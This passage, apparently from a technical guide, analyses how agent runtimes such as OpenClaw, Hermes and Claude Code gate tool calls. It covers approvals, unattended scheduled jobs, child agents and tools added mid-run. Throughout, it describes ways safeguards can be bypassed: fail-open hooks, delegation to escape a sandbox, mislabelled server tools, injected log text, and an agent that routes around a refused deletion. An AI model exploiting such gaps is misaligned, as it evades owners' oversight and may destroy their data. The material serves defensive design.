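If the owner taps "deny" on a phone just as a colleague clicks "allow" on the web page, each answer triggers an update that changes the record only if it is still pending and the deadline has not passed. The database checks and changes the record in one indivisible step, so only one answer takes effect and the other person sees the recorded result. This prevents contradictory outcomes, but it doesn't give "deny" priority if "allow" arrives first.

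The record of a one-time approval stays in the allowed state after the command runs, so a second atomic update marks the approval as used to prevent reuse. The gateway keeps the finished record for 30 days.

The record survives a restart, but the waiting tool call does not. The call is kept only in memory because it can contain sensitive details. When the gateway starts, it cancels every approval still pending from the previous process. A person who opens an old link the next morning can see what happened but can't start the deletion.

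The link gives no authority to approve. A reviewer needs an authenticated connection, general permission to handle approvals and the right to decide on that particular record, which administrators have. If the request names reviewer devices, only those and devices with administrator rights may decide. If it names none, the device that made the request may approve it if it has the general permission. Such an approval confirms what the requester wants but doesn't add a second person's judgement. For Slack, OpenClaw's *Plugin permission requests* describes separate reviewer lists for individual plugins and tools. OpenClaw checks the list again when an answer arrives, so a former reviewer may still see the question but can't approve it.

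Every way of answering needs the same permission check. In OpenClaw versions before 2026.2.2, answers sent by chat command bypassed that check, according to *OpenClaw < 2026.2.2* (2026), an entry in OSV's database of open-source vulnerabilities.

OpenClaw also used to let a plugin specify that a call should go ahead if nobody answered, as described in the June 2026 version of its *Plugin permission requests*. By mid-July, OpenClaw still accepted that option in plugin code but ignored it, and by September its stated rule was "Unresolved approvals always deny". A plugin's question now expires after two minutes by default and ten at most.

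That statement covers questions from plugins, but OpenClaw still documents a fallback setting for questions about host commands. By default, the setting refuses the command when a question times out, but an operator can change it to let many commands run. The July design ruled this out as the final behaviour, so the change seems incomplete for commands. An operator who has changed the fallback should check it.

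### Replies and attachments as effects

A reply that the runtime sends without a tool call needs its own checks, because nobody can take back a message that others have read.

An OpenClaw agent can send a message in two ways. If it calls the message tool, the `before_tool_call` handlers receive the call and can request approval. The request can include details that the plugin declares, for example that an email will go to three external recipients. OpenClaw displays these details but doesn't enforce them. If the agent instead ends its turn with a reply, those handlers never receive the text.

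In OpenClaw, a directive in the reply text can also attach a file. Plugin authors are meant to use structured fields instead, but OpenClaw may still convert the older form in final replies for compatibility. Before delivery, OpenClaw checks a local file against the agent's file-read policy and a list of permitted types. It ignores a directive for a remote file unless the file is at a public HTTPS address.

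By default, OpenClaw lets an agent attach any file of a permitted type that it can read on the host, but warns that the check does not scan for secrets. An agent that can read a text file full of passwords can therefore also send it. A stricter setting limits attachments to the workspace and a few approved locations. This limit has to apply on every delivery route. According to OSV, up to version 2026.4.14, one route for audio in the web chat did not check that local files were in a permitted folder.

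Plugins can inspect outgoing messages at two hooks. At `message_sending`, each handler receives the original text and the last rewrite overrides earlier ones, so a filter may approve text that another plugin then replaces. At `reply_payload_sending`, each handler receives the previous handler's output, according to OpenClaw. A filter that must see the latest version therefore belongs at this hook, after the other handlers.

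Both delivery hooks fail open. If a handler crashes or exceeds its 15-second limit, OpenClaw logs the failure, skips the handler and continues with the delivery. This is reasonable for a plugin that formats text, because a bug in it would otherwise silence the agent, but wrong for a filter that removes passwords. Such a filter has to catch its own errors, set a shorter time limit and cancel the message whenever the check doesn't finish.

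These hooks run in OpenClaw's core, which also handles queueing and retries. According to OpenClaw's *Channel outbound API*, the plugin for each chat platform performs the actual send. Delivery therefore has something like a dispatch point, but a plugin that sent a message without going through the core would bypass the hooks.

Depending on the settings, the Hermes gateway posts the agent's tool activity to the chat before the reply arrives. This includes shell commands, so members of a group may see the name of the backup folder or anything else a command contains. Nous Research offers a mode that writes this activity to a log file instead and masks credentials there. The model can also end a turn without a message by replying with only a silence marker, which the gateway keeps in the session's history but doesn't send.

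The audience for a reply can change before delivery. After a crash, Hermes tries to resend a stored reply up to three times within 24 hours, and it labels any reply that the chat may already have received. In a group, the resent reply may reach members who joined after the model wrote it.

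## How runtimes gate scheduled jobs and background work

When a scheduled job runs at 3 a.m., nobody is awake to approve its tool calls. If the model outputs a command to delete a folder of backups, the runtime can refuse it immediately, approve every call, follow rules that someone set in advance, or suspend the run until a person returns. Refusing protects the backups but may leave the job unfinished every night. Approving every call lets the job finish but also allows any other command the model outputs. Advance rules cover only the actions the operator foresaw. Suspending leaves the decision to a person, but the folder may have changed by the time they answer.

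### Hermes's settings for unattended runs

Hermes has a separate setting for each kind of run in which it expects nobody to answer:

| Setting | Runs it covers |
|---|---|
| `cron_mode` | Scheduled jobs |
| `single_query_mode` | One-shot runs from the command line, which handle a single request and exit |
| `unattended_mode` | Runs that a webhook or another program starts |

All three default to `deny`, so Hermes refuses a flagged command immediately instead of waiting for the question to expire. The alternative, `approve`, lets every flagged command run unless the fixed blocklist or a deny rule stops it.

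Nous Research makes one exception for programs that connect through the API. If the client program can receive an approval request and answer it, Hermes still sends one, even under `deny`. The exception doesn't require a person to answer, so a client that approves every request automatically would qualify.

Under `deny`, Hermes blocks a shell command in a scheduled job only if it matches the list of dangerous patterns, so a job that checks free disk space runs as usual. The same settings apply to each Python script as a whole, so `deny` blocks even harmless scripts.

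A refusal doesn't end the run. Nous Research says that the agent "must find another path". It may report that the deletion needs a person, but it may also delete the files in a way that the pattern list misses. A user's deny rule, by contrast, comes with an instruction not to retry or rephrase the command. An operator who wants to prohibit the deletion needs both a deny rule and a smaller tool set, because `cron_mode: deny` only determines what happens to flagged commands.

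A job can also appear to succeed after a refusal. Hermes records a run as failed if an error stops it or if the agent begins its final response with a failure marker. If Hermes refuses a job's only deletion and the agent omits the marker, the run still counts as completed, and the owner learns of the refusal only if the delivered report mentions it.

### What still runs under `deny`

An entry on Hermes's permanent allowlist can be a rule key, the name of the dangerous pattern that a command matched. Nous Research states that Hermes accepts rule keys in unattended runs even under `deny`. A user who can see the folder and stop the run may therefore store a permission that a nightly job later uses on another folder.

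Setting the general approval mode to off (`approvals.mode: off`) turns off approval questions for every chat and scheduled job in the same profile (a set of settings, credentials and jobs; one installation can have several). `cron_mode: deny` then has no effect, because Hermes no longer asks about flagged commands. The change takes effect immediately, so a user who turns questions off for an afternoon task and forgets to turn them back on also turns them off for jobs that run overnight. The `/yolo` command is safer for a single task because it covers only the chat in which the user typed it.

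An operator's spending limit for an MCP server still applies in `off` mode. A call that would exceed the limit requires approval, and Hermes refuses the call if nobody can answer.

### Who creates a job and whose authority it uses

A Hermes user can create a job with a typed command, from the command line, in the dashboard, or by asking the agent, which then calls a job-management tool. When someone creates or updates a job, Hermes scans its prompt for signs of prompt injection and credential theft. The scan can catch a suspicious instruction, but it can't verify that the owner wants an instruction like "delete old backups" carried out. An operator can create the job paused so that someone can review it before the first run.

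By default, a scheduled run can't create or edit jobs. Nous Research says this is to prevent runaway scheduling loops. The restriction also makes it harder for a run misled by a web page to schedule more work for itself. However, the jobs are stored in a plain file, and Nous Research advises against letting the agent edit it directly. An operator should therefore also check whether the agent's file and shell tools can write to it.

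Hermes keeps all of a profile's jobs in one table owned by the user. It records the chat where each job was created so it can deliver the result there, but the job's tools and credentials come from the profile. A deletion scheduled by a guest can therefore run with the owner's authority unless the gate can identify who created the job. Restricting the typed scheduling command may not help, because the guest can ask the agent in plain language to call the scheduling tool.

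OpenClaw restricts job creation more tightly. According to OpenClaw's *Cron*, every change to a job through its scheduling commands requires administrator permission. Listed owners and administrators can also ask the agent to change any job, whoever created it. OpenClaw says a job created in chat keeps its creator's account and the tool restrictions that applied at the time. A job that runs in an isolated session doesn't inherit elevated permissions from an earlier run.

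### What can change before the job runs

Much of a scheduled job's behaviour depends on the settings in effect when it fires. In Hermes, a job without its own model setting uses the default model at that time. A job that one model handled carefully during testing may therefore run later on a different model.

Hermes also chooses a job's tools when the job fires. If the job has its own list of tool groups, that list takes priority over the general setting for scheduled jobs. For example, if an operator removes the terminal from the general setting, jobs without their own list lose it, but jobs that list it keep it. An operator who tightens the policy therefore has to review individual jobs too. If Hermes can't read the general setting, the run fails instead of starting with every tool.

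OpenClaw's stored restrictions stop an old job from gaining tools when the policy becomes looser. The job may also keep tools that a stricter policy forbids, so an operator who tightens the policy should check that the new limits apply to old jobs.

The stored prompt is only part of the job's instructions. A Hermes job can also load skills, read an instruction file from a project folder and receive the output of other jobs. Anyone who can edit the instruction file can influence the next run without editing the job. The recipients can also change, because a job set to deliver to `all` sends its report to every channel connected when it runs, including any the owner added after the job was created.

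### Scheduled work without a model

OpenClaw's *Automation payloads* lists four kinds of scheduled work: a system event, an agent turn, a command and a script. Only the first two involve the model. OpenClaw runs a scheduled command directly in the gateway process, so the approval settings for the agent's shell commands don't apply. Scheduled scripts are available by default, though OpenClaw documents a setting that disables them.

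In Hermes, even an ordinary agent job can begin with a script, which may skip the model call if it isn't needed. Hermes accepts only scripts inside a dedicated folder and removes its own credentials from the scripts' environment. These limits reduce what a script can reach, but they don't prevent it from deleting local backups.

The scripts folder needs operating-system protection, like the gate's configuration file, because a later write to the script changes what the scheduler runs.

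### After an interruption

If the machine stops while a job is deleting backups, the scheduler may be unable to determine how many the job deleted. Hermes records each attempt before starting it. Once it confirms that the process running the job has ended, it marks the attempt as unknown and never reruns it automatically. The next scheduled run still starts on time, so the owner has until then to inspect the folder. Nous Research says this record doesn't guarantee that each effect happens exactly once.

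Hermes retries a recurring job after 5, 15 and 30 minutes if the job failed because of a network error before any call to the model. Nous Research says such a retry can't duplicate an effect, because the model had not acted. That reasoning covers tool calls, but a script attached to the job may already have changed something.

A job can also miss its scheduled time because the gateway was down. Nous Research says in one place that a late run is allowed only within a window of at most two hours, but in another it describes a single catch-up run even after a long outage. The operator can turn catch-up off for a job that shouldn't run late, such as a deletion that assumes nobody is using the folder at 3 a.m. OpenClaw delays overdue isolated jobs after a restart so that its chat connections can start first.

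Hermes also has a global pause command that prevents new scheduled runs but leaves current ones running. Cancelling a run stops it at the next opportunity but can't restore files it has already deleted.

### Turns that nobody typed

The model can also act in an ordinary conversation without a new user message, for example after a notice from a background process or a tick of the repeating `/loop` command. Hermes still requests approval for whole scripts in these turns, even when a user is attached.

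A user who is present can answer an approval question, but may not have asked for the action. Suppose the owner is discussing a spreadsheet when the backup copy finishes, and the notice starts a turn in which the model outputs a Python script to delete the originals. The owner may have forgotten about the backups and isn't watching for a deletion. The notice may also contain output from the process, such as file names or log lines that somebody else wrote, which can influence the model. An approval question gives the owner a chance to notice the deletion before it happens.

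The text of a message can't establish who started a turn, because a plugin can write a message that reads exactly like a user's. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's hook for submitted prompts also runs for turns that the program starts on its own, so code that treats every submitted prompt as a human request would get the origin of those turns wrong.

Delivering a job's report can itself start an agent turn, because Hermes can send the output to a bot's own chat, where the bot receives it as an incoming message and may act on it. A line from a log that one job reports can then end up in another agent's instructions. Hermes handles reports to people more cautiously. If a user replies to a report that has the standard header, Hermes marks the quoted text as a past delivery so that the agent doesn't treat the tasks in it as new requests.

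### When the requester is missing

A run started by a timer has no sender, so a gate that depends on the sender needs a rule for such runs. OpenClaw advises plugin authors to decide explicitly whether an automated run with no requester should pass.

A small difference in a gate's code can accidentally let through a call that has no requester. One gate might allow a deletion only if the requester is the owner, while another might block it only if there is a requester who isn't the owner. Both work in chat, but the second allows the deletion when the requester is missing.

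A better rule could be to let runs with no requester list backups and write reports but not delete anything, with exceptions for particular jobs. Refusing every call from these runs would disable many useful jobs, and allowing every call would give all automated runs the same rights. OpenClaw gives the handler a session key and labels the sessions of isolated jobs with the job's identifier, so a plugin could permit one deletion tool for one known job. That permission would still need to depend on who may edit the job, since an edit could change the job's purpose without changing its identifier.

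### Processes that keep running

An agent can start a process that outlasts the tool call. The gate receives the command that starts the process. In Claude Code, for example, a hook that runs before a shell call receives the command and a field indicating that it will run in the background, according to Anthropic.

An agent may open a database program with a harmless shell command, then delete data by typing into the program, without running another shell command. A gate covers that input only if the runtime treats it as a separate call and checks its content. An operator who allows interactive programs should test whether the gate also checks the text sent to them.

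A process can also act without further input. For example, a script might watch a folder and delete each backup after copying it. A new deny rule can block the next command to start such a script, but it doesn't stop a script that is already running. Claude Code offers a hook that runs when a watched file changes. The hook can report the change but can't prevent it.

Stopping a job doesn't necessarily stop everything it started. When a Hermes user cancels a script job, Hermes terminates the script and its background processes. For an agent job, Nous Research promises only to interrupt the current turn. When an isolated job's run ends, OpenClaw tries to close the processes it has tracked for that job, but describes this as best-effort. The documents show that the runtimes check how a process starts and sometimes clean up afterward, but not that a gate supervises the process while it runs.

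Runtimes may also use separate tools for background commands, such as Claude Code's Monitor tool. According to Anthropic, hooks registered for ordinary shell commands also run for Monitor commands as of version 2.1.314, and can deny those commands but not approve them. An operator with an older version should register a hook for Monitor as well.

### Suspending a call until someone returns

Claude Code lets a hook return "defer" in a non-interactive run. Suppose another program starts Claude Code at night and the model requests the backup deletion:

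1. The hook defers the call, and the turn ends without running it.
2. Claude Code keeps the pending call in the session's record and returns its name and arguments to the program.
3. The program shows the request to the owner in the morning.
4. After the owner answers, the program resumes the session, and the same call triggers the hook again.
5. The hook allows or denies the call.

The second hook run lets the gate check whether the folder has changed, but the hook's author has to write that check. There is no deadline for an answer, but by default Claude Code deletes the stored session after 30 days. If the tool is unavailable when the session resumes, the call doesn't run.

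Deferral works only when the model makes a single tool call in the turn. If the model requests the deletion and a disk check together, Claude Code ignores the deferral and applies its normal permission rules, so an existing rule that allows the deletion would let it run. An operator who relies on "defer" should therefore not pre-approve the deletion tool, because Claude Code normally refuses a call that needs approval when nobody is available to give it.

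The hook must also work reliably when no one is there to respond. By default, a shell hook that crashes or times out doesn't block the call, though Anthropic now offers a setting to block it. A timeout in a hook built with Anthropic's developer kit does block the call. Before version 2.1.210, Claude Code reported such a timeout to the model as a user's rejection, so unattended sessions stopped and waited for input. A gate should therefore record why it refused a call, since a failed check and a person's refusal require different responses.

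Cloudflare, which hosts applications on its own network, describes in *Human-in-the-loop patterns* a workflow that can wait for months without keeping the agent running. In the example, an expense claim waits up to seven days, with a reminder after four hours and escalation to a manager after 24 hours. If nobody answers, the workflow stops with an error and doesn't process the expense.

Cloudflare also has a version for model-written code. When the code reaches a protected call, the runtime records the method and arguments and pauses before the tool runs. After approval, it reruns the code from the start, taking the results of completed calls from a log so that their effects don't occur twice, and then performs the approved call.

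This prevents duplicate effects, but it can preserve old information. If the code listed the backup folder on Monday and the owner approved the deletion on Thursday, the second pass would use Monday's listing. The recheck that the UT Austin lecture recommends would catch any changes since Monday if the deletion tool compared the folder with the approved listing. Developers who copy Cloudflare's examples should add authentication, because the sample web page supplies the approver's name itself.

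### The cost of refusing by default

If Hermes refuses the deletion every night, the disk fills up and the owner gains little from scheduling the job. A frustrated owner may switch `cron_mode` to `approve`, which permits far more than the deletion. Hermes also refuses all Python scripts, even harmless ones, which adds to the frustration.

When jobs run unattended, a wrong approval can repeat for many nights before anyone notices. The UT Austin lecture therefore says that an operator's absence must never count as permission. It proposes that a blocked action return the reason it was blocked, the current state and a prepared next step. For the backup job, the owner would find a list of files and a deletion ready for approval in the morning. A delay of a few hours is usually acceptable for old backups but not for an urgent response to a failing server.

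Rules granted in advance can avoid much of that delay if they are narrow enough. Hermes's allowlist accepts exact commands, broader patterns and rule keys. However, Hermes explicitly guarantees only that rule keys work in unattended runs, and a key for recursive deletion doesn't specify a folder. An operator should first test whether an exact-command entry works in a scheduled job. The entries Hermes suggests from past approvals can also be too broad. In the documented example, it suggests `git push *`, a pattern for uploading code, after 14 approvals. That pattern also matches a forced push, which can overwrite work on the server, so the operator would need a deny rule to exclude it.

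Permission to use one tool is often easier to limit than permission to run a shell command. Instead of a shell, the operator could give the nightly job a tool that only moves backups older than 30 days to a holding folder. The UT Austin lecture allows reversible local changes to run automatically if someone can see and undo them, but calls for two people or an emergency procedure for destructive actions. The job could then move the files every night, and the owner could approve their permanent deletion once a week.

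Refusal is the better default for actions that nobody considered in advance. It becomes impractical when the runtime supports only broad exceptions, because the owner must then choose between a job that fails and one that is allowed to do almost anything.

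## How runtimes gate delegated agents and tools loaded during a run

Limiting a nightly job to one narrow tool controls only what the job can do when it starts. While the job runs, the agent may start a child agent that makes its own tool calls, or a connected server may add a tool. The operator's rules then have to cover agents and tools that didn't exist when the operator wrote the rules.

### What a child may do

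A child agent should be able to do only what its parent's limits and its own configuration both allow. Without this rule, an agent that isn't allowed to delete backups could start a child agent that is, and instruct it to delete them.

The child therefore gets only the tools that appear on both lists, and it runs in a sandbox if either side requires one. Spawn depth is the number of further levels of children that an agent may start. A child gets one level fewer than its parent has left, or its own limit if that is lower. An invented example:

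| | Parent's limits | Child's configuration | What the child gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Read files, shell, list snapshots, delegate | Read files, shell, delete snapshots, delegate | Read files, shell |
| Sandbox | On | Off | On |
| Further levels of children | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The child can't delete snapshots because the parent can't, and it can't list them because its own configuration leaves that tool out. Both lists include delegation, but creating the child uses up the parent's last level of delegation, so the runtime removes the delegation tool from the child. The sandbox row matters as much as the tool list, because a runtime that compared only tools would give this child the same shell as its parent but let that shell run directly on the host.

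The rule should also cover credentials and approvals. If a person approves one deletion by the parent, the child shouldn't be able to use that approval for another. The parent's limits may become stricter while the child is working, so the gate should check each of the child's calls against the current limits, not a copy made when the child started.

### Delegation in Hermes

Hermes agents delegate with the `delegate_task` tool. It has no parameter for choosing the child's tools, so the model can't give a child a tool the parent lacks. According to Nous Research, the child gets the parent's tool groups, except the tools for asking the user a question, writing to shared memory, sending messages to other platforms and scheduling jobs. By default, the child also can't delegate. An operator can allow more levels of delegation, with no upper limit. With three levels and three children per agent,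 27 agents could be working at the lowest level at once.

These limits keep a child from exceeding its parent, but they don't restrict it to the tools its task needs. A child that only needs to read a report still gets the terminal if its parent has it. Nous Research's *Subagent Lifecycle API* describes a setting that lets plugins narrow the tool groups of children they start, and Hermes rejects a request that names an unknown group or one the parent doesn't have.

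Removing a tool doesn't always stop a child agent from doing what the tool did. A child keeps the terminal and the Python tool, and Hermes has shell commands for scheduling jobs and sending messages. An operator who relies on the tools being removed should test whether a child can run those commands.

An optional plugin lets operators make an exception to the inheritance rule. Its profile routes run a child under another Hermes profile, with that profile's credentials and terminal policy. The model picks the profile for each task from the names and descriptions the operator has listed. If the parent's profile runs commands in a container and a listed profile runs them on the host, the parent can get work done on the host by delegating it. In effect, the parent has its own authority plus that of every listed profile. Nous Research warns operators to list only profiles whose keys and terminal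 access they are happy for the agent to use. If the plugin is missing or can't run, Hermes returns an error instead of starting the child under the default settings.

### Checking a child's calls

According to Nous Research, turns that an attached user typed are exempt from whole-script approval, but child agents and side tasks that the user starts with `/bg` or `/btw` are not. A script that deletes backups can therefore run without approval in the parent but needs it in a child. The stricter treatment makes sense for children, because the parent model wrote their instructions and the user may never have read them.

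The settings for unattended runs also apply to child agents. In a one-shot run from the command line, the parent waits for its children, but Nous Research says that waiting doesn't approve their commands. An operator should still test where a question about a child's shell command appears in an ordinary chat, especially if the user has moved on to another topic.

A gate built as a plugin has to link child agents to their parent. Nous Research's *Event Hooks* explains that in Hermes, the `pre_tool_call` hook, which runs before a tool call, receives a conversation identifier that a child shares with its parent, and a separate session identifier. Suppose a plugin allows five deletions and counts them by session. A parent and ten children, the default maximum at one time, could together make 55 deletions, because each of the 11 sessions has its own count. If the plugin counts by conversation,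 the total stays at five.

In Claude Code, child agents inherit permission rules from the parent conversation. According to Anthropic, a hook that runs inside a child also receives the child's identifier and type. A gate can use these to refuse a deletion by a child even when a rule allows it for the parent. Without such a check, a permission that someone granted while watching the parent also applies to every child.

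Hooks that report a child agent's start are less useful for gating. Hermes ignores the return value of its `subagent_start` hook, and OpenClaw lists its subagent hooks among those that can't make decisions. To prevent delegation, a gate has to block the tool call that requests it. If a plugin starts the child directly, there may be no such call, in which case the gate has to catch the child's own tool calls.

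When a parent agent in Hermes redirects a running child, the child receives the new instruction as a user message, according to Nous Research. A gate must not treat that message as a person's consent. Hermes does check who may send these instructions, and knowing a child's identifier isn't enough. A parent can control only agents in its own tree, and a client program must be connected to the session that started the child.

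A child agent's background processes can also keep running after it finishes. Hermes normally stops them at that point, but the child may first hand up to three to its parent, with a sentence explaining what each one is for. Hermes verifies that each process is running and that the child owns it, but does not verify the explanation. A child could describe a process as "copying backups" without mentioning that it will also delete the originals.

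### Who sees a child's approval request

Often no one is watching a child agent's session, so a question that appears only there may expire unanswered. OpenClaw's July 2026 design for approvals would also show the question in the sessions that own the child. A child session can have two owners, the session that requested it and the one that now controls it, and these may belong to different people.

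Suppose a user asks an agent to clean up a server. The agent starts a clean-up child, which starts a backup child. A colleague then takes control of the backup child from another session, and the backup child requests a deletion. OpenClaw would decide where to show the request as follows:

1. It puts the backup child's session on a list.
2. It looks up that session's owners and adds the colleague's session and the clean-up child's session.
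3. It looks up the owners of each added session in turn. The clean-up child leads to the user's chat, and the colleague's session has no owner.
4. It skips any session already on the list, which prevents endless loops, and stops when no owners remain or the list has 64 sessions.

This is a breadth-first search, so it adds the nearest owners before more distant ones. If the list fills up, the search leaves out the most distant sessions, which could include the chat where a person started the work. That would take an unusually large tree. Because no session has more than two owners, all owners up to five steps away always fit (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63).

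Being on the list doesn't give anyone the right to approve. According to OpenClaw, a viewer needs general permission to handle approvals just to see the request in an owning session, and that request's reviewer rules still apply. The user may therefore see the deletion request without being able to approve it.

The request also stays out of the parent model's conversation and doesn't start a turn there. If the parent could read and answer the request, it could approve, without any person deciding, work it had delegated to another agent.

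OpenClaw saves the list when the child makes the request and uses it again to announce the outcome. Every session that displayed the question is therefore notified that it is closed, even if control of the child has changed. A session that takes control after the request isn't on the list, so its user may have to find the request on the general approval page.

The design left this delivery to the last of five planned stages, and at the time OpenClaw didn't send approval events to owning sessions. The design's planned tests cover children with two different owners, changes of owner, loops and the limit of 64. Before relying on this feature, an operator should run a nested child and check where its question appears.

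Showing users more permission requests also interrupts them more often. Anthropic notes that several child agents may each ask for permission, and suggests approving specific tools automatically or setting permission rules that child agents inherit. This is reasonable for reading files, but for deletion it would remove the permission request in the sessions that people watch least.

### Agents inside another company's program

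OpenClaw can hand a run to Codex, which has its own tools, called native tools, for tasks such as running commands. Codex executes these tools itself, so OpenClaw doesn't dispatch the calls and has to rely on Codex to report each one before it runs.

Codex announces its native tool calls, and OpenClaw passes the announcements to its `before_tool_call` handlers. According to OpenClaw, a rule about who may use which tool therefore also covers native calls. Handlers can observe or block these calls but not rewrite them, so a plugin that protects backups by redirecting deletions to a holding folder won't work here and should block the deletions instead. The operator should also test whether a native call still runs with its original parameters after OpenClaw rejects a rewrite.

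Other protections may stop at the same boundary:

- When a handler requests approval for a native call, OpenClaw can leave the question to Codex's own approval system. The operator then has to check who receives that question and what happens if nobody answers.
- The hook that adds environment variables to commands works for OpenClaw's own command tool, but not for every shell that another program provides.
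- Plugins can remove passwords from tool results before OpenClaw stores them. They can't rewrite the records that Codex keeps of its native tools.

Hermes can also use Codex as an MCP server, and Nous Research's *MCP (Model Context Protocol)* includes a ready-made configuration for this. Hermes then receives a single tool call that gives Codex a task. Codex runs the commands for that task in another process under its own rules, so Hermes can't check them against its list of dangerous commands. It is safest to assume that approving the call approves everything Codex can do with its own settings and credentials.

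Hermes can also act as an MCP server through an official plugin, which lets Claude Code or another client read Hermes's conversations, send messages through it and optionally use some of its tools. Installing the plugin adds an entry point, which the operator should test like the others.

### How tools arrive during a run

MCP servers can change the tools they offer while an agent is connected. For example, a database server might add tools after someone loads a new schema, or remove tools when a service goes offline. According to Nous Research, the server notifies Hermes when its tool list changes, and Hermes fetches the new list and updates its tool registry without any action from the user.

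New tools can arrive in several other ways:

- A user can ask in chat for a server from Nous Research's reviewed catalogue. After the user completes a setup card, Hermes registers the server's tools and the agent can call them in the same turn.
- The `/reload-mcp` command reads the server configuration again. It also checks for tools that were unavailable earlier, such as those of a plugin that was missing a credential.
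- A running Hermes gateway watches its configuration file and connects to newly added servers by itself. Since the agent's file tools can write to that file, this is another reason to protect it with operating-system permissions.
- Some runtimes offer tool search, in which the model starts with a search function and loads other tools as it finds them.

Hermes can also register a server's tools before connecting to the server. In this "lazy" mode, it takes the tool list from a saved copy and starts the server only when the model first calls one of the tools. The tool description given to the model may then be older than the server that runs the tool.

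Plugins and skills can also bring in new code. OpenClaw's `before_install` hook can stop an installation after a built-in scan. This is a useful early check, but it evaluates the package, not the calls the agent later makes with it.

### Filtering the list and checking the call

A runtime can control new tools by filtering the list it gives the model, or by checking each call when the model makes it. Filtering keeps the model from wasting turns on tools it can't use, and text on a web page is less likely to persuade the model to call a dangerous tool that isn't in its instructions. But the filter reflects the rules and tools that existed when the runtime built the list.

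Suppose a storage server offers tools for listing, creating and deleting snapshots, and the operator excludes `delete_snapshot`. If the server later adds `purge_snapshots`, the exclude list lets it through because nobody has added it to the list. An include list containing only the listing and creating tools would block it. Include lists apply Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults to tool names.

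In Hermes, operators can end up without an include list by accident. When they install a server from the catalogue, Hermes shows a checklist of its tools. If they select all of them, Nous Research says, Hermes writes no filter, so any tools the server adds later are enabled too. Hermes also writes no filter if it can't reach the server during installation and the catalogue entry has no default selection. For one server with about 3,300 tools, the catalogue deliberately uses an exclude list, so tools added later are enabled unless they match a pattern on the list.

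The two runtimes also differ in how they handle a tool that is on both lists. Hermes registers it, whereas in OpenClaw a deny entry always takes precedence. An operator who moves a configuration from OpenClaw to Hermes could therefore enable a tool that OpenClaw had blocked.

Filtering also removes tools with a delay. If an operator removes a server from the configuration, the Hermes gateway closes the connection within about a minute. Until then, a deletion requested through that server can still run unless something checks the call against the current rules. A model can also output any tool name, including one it saw earlier in the conversation, so the dispatch point has to refuse calls to tools that are no longer in the run's effective tool set.

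The gate therefore needs to check each call when it is made and refuse any tool that has no rule. In Hermes, that check can use the `pre_tool_call` hook, which blocks the call if the handler crashes or exceeds its time limit (30 seconds by default). Nous Research says the hook runs before every built-in and plugin tool. It should also run for MCP tools, since they go into the same registry, but the description doesn't name them. A test call would show whether it does.

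Both controls are worth keeping. OpenClaw's hook can block a tool that is on the model's list, but even a faulty hook can't add one that the runtime left out.

### Whether a name still means the same tool

Rules for tools usually depend on names, but two different tools can end up with the same name. Hermes puts a prefix and the server's name before each MCP tool's name, so a file server's `read_file` becomes `mcp_filesystem_read_file` and can't replace the built-in tool. It also turns hyphens and dots into underscores, so servers called `my-api` and `my_api` would produce the same names for the same tools. A server called `backup` with a tool `old_delete` would also clash with a server called `backup_old` with a tool `delete`, because both would become `mcp_backup_old_delete`. An operator can avoid both problems by choosing clearly different server names.

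OpenClaw deliberately uses the name `exec` for more than one tool. `exec` normally receives a shell command, but in code mode it receives a JavaScript or TypeScript program, which a gate that looks for dangerous shell commands would misread. OpenClaw therefore gives the handler two extra fields, one for the kind of tool and one for the programming language if it is known. OpenClaw sets these fields itself, so the gate doesn't have to guess from the text. It also lists the files that a call may touch, but says that this list can be incomplete or too broad.

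Matching names by pattern creates other gaps. Anthropic gives the example of a Claude Code hook that protects files containing secrets by running when the model calls the `Write` or `Edit` tool. If the model writes to the same file with a shell command, the hook doesn't run. The hook also looks for a forward slash in the file's path, so it misses the file on Windows, where paths have backslashes.

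Patterns don't transfer well between runtimes either. In Claude Code, `^mcp__` matches all MCP tools because their names begin with `mcp` and two underscores. Hermes uses only one underscore, so the pattern would miss a name such as `mcp_github_create_issue`.

Anthropic recommends using patterns to limit hooks to specific tools whenever possible. This saves time when a hook has a narrow purpose, such as formatting files. A gate that has to cover every tool should instead run without a pattern and sort the calls in its own code, where it can refuse any tool it doesn't recognise.

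A tool can also change while its name stays the same. Suppose a user permanently approves `delete_snapshot`, which takes one date. The server later adds an optional parameter that deletes all earlier snapshots too, and Hermes picks up the new definition when it refreshes its tool list. A permission stored only under the name would cover the new behaviour.

The digest that the UT Austin lecture uses for actions could protect against this. The gate would store a digest of the tool's server, name, description and schema (the definition of its parameters) with the approval, and ask for approval again if any of them changed. Hermes removes invisible characters from tool descriptions, which makes it harder for a server to hide instructions to the model in them, but removing these characters doesn't detect a visible change in meaning.

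Changed parameters also affect gates that rewrite calls. In Hermes, a hook returns only the parameters it changes, and the rest stay the same. If it replaces the date in the example, the new parameter for earlier snapshots stays as the model set it. In Claude Code, the hook's output replaces the whole input, so a hook that builds the input from known parameters would drop the new one. Dropping it is safer in this case, but can break a tool that needs it.

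No digest can detect new code behind an unchanged definition. In one of Nous Research's examples, Hermes starts a browser server with the version tag "latest" and shuts it down at least once a day. The next call restarts it, possibly in a newer version, while its tools stay registered under the same names. An operator can pin the version of a local server, but for a remote server, the operator has to trust whoever runs it or limit what its credentials allow.

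### Untrusted servers and spending limits

When an operator marks an MCP server as untrusted, Hermes requests approval before each call to a tool on that server that can change something. Tools labeled read-only run without approval. In MCP, the server supplies that label, so an untrusted server could label a deletion tool as read-only. An operator who wants to rely on the approval prompt should check the labels against what the tools do and exclude any that are mislabeled.

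The `/yolo` command and the `approvals.mode: off` setting also turn off this prompt, with the same scope as for other approval prompts. According to Nous Research, starting Hermes with `--yolo` turns it off for that process's sessions. A call that deletes snapshots on an untrusted server would then run without asking for approval.

None of these settings lifts a spending limit. The operator can declare what each tool on a server costs and set a limit for each chat. Suppose an image costs 20 credits, an animation costs 5 to 20, and the limit is 100. Hermes counts the upper figure, so three images and two animations use up the limit even if they cost only 70. Every paid call after that requires approval, even on a fully trusted server. The user can approve only one call at a time, and earlier "always" answers don't apply.

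The limit helps control spending within a single conversation, but it is a weak budget over longer periods. Hermes keeps the total in memory, so a restart sets it back to zero. Each scheduled run also has its own total, so a nightly job with a limit of 100 credits could spend 3,000 in 30 nights without exceeding it.

Tools added late weaken the limit further, because Hermes treats a tool with no declared cost as free. If the server later adds an expensive video tool, calls to it don't count toward the limit until the operator declares its cost. An include list would keep the tool out until then. If the cost table or the limit is malformed, Hermes doesn't load the server, but a misspelled tool name only produces a warning.

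### Requests that come from the server

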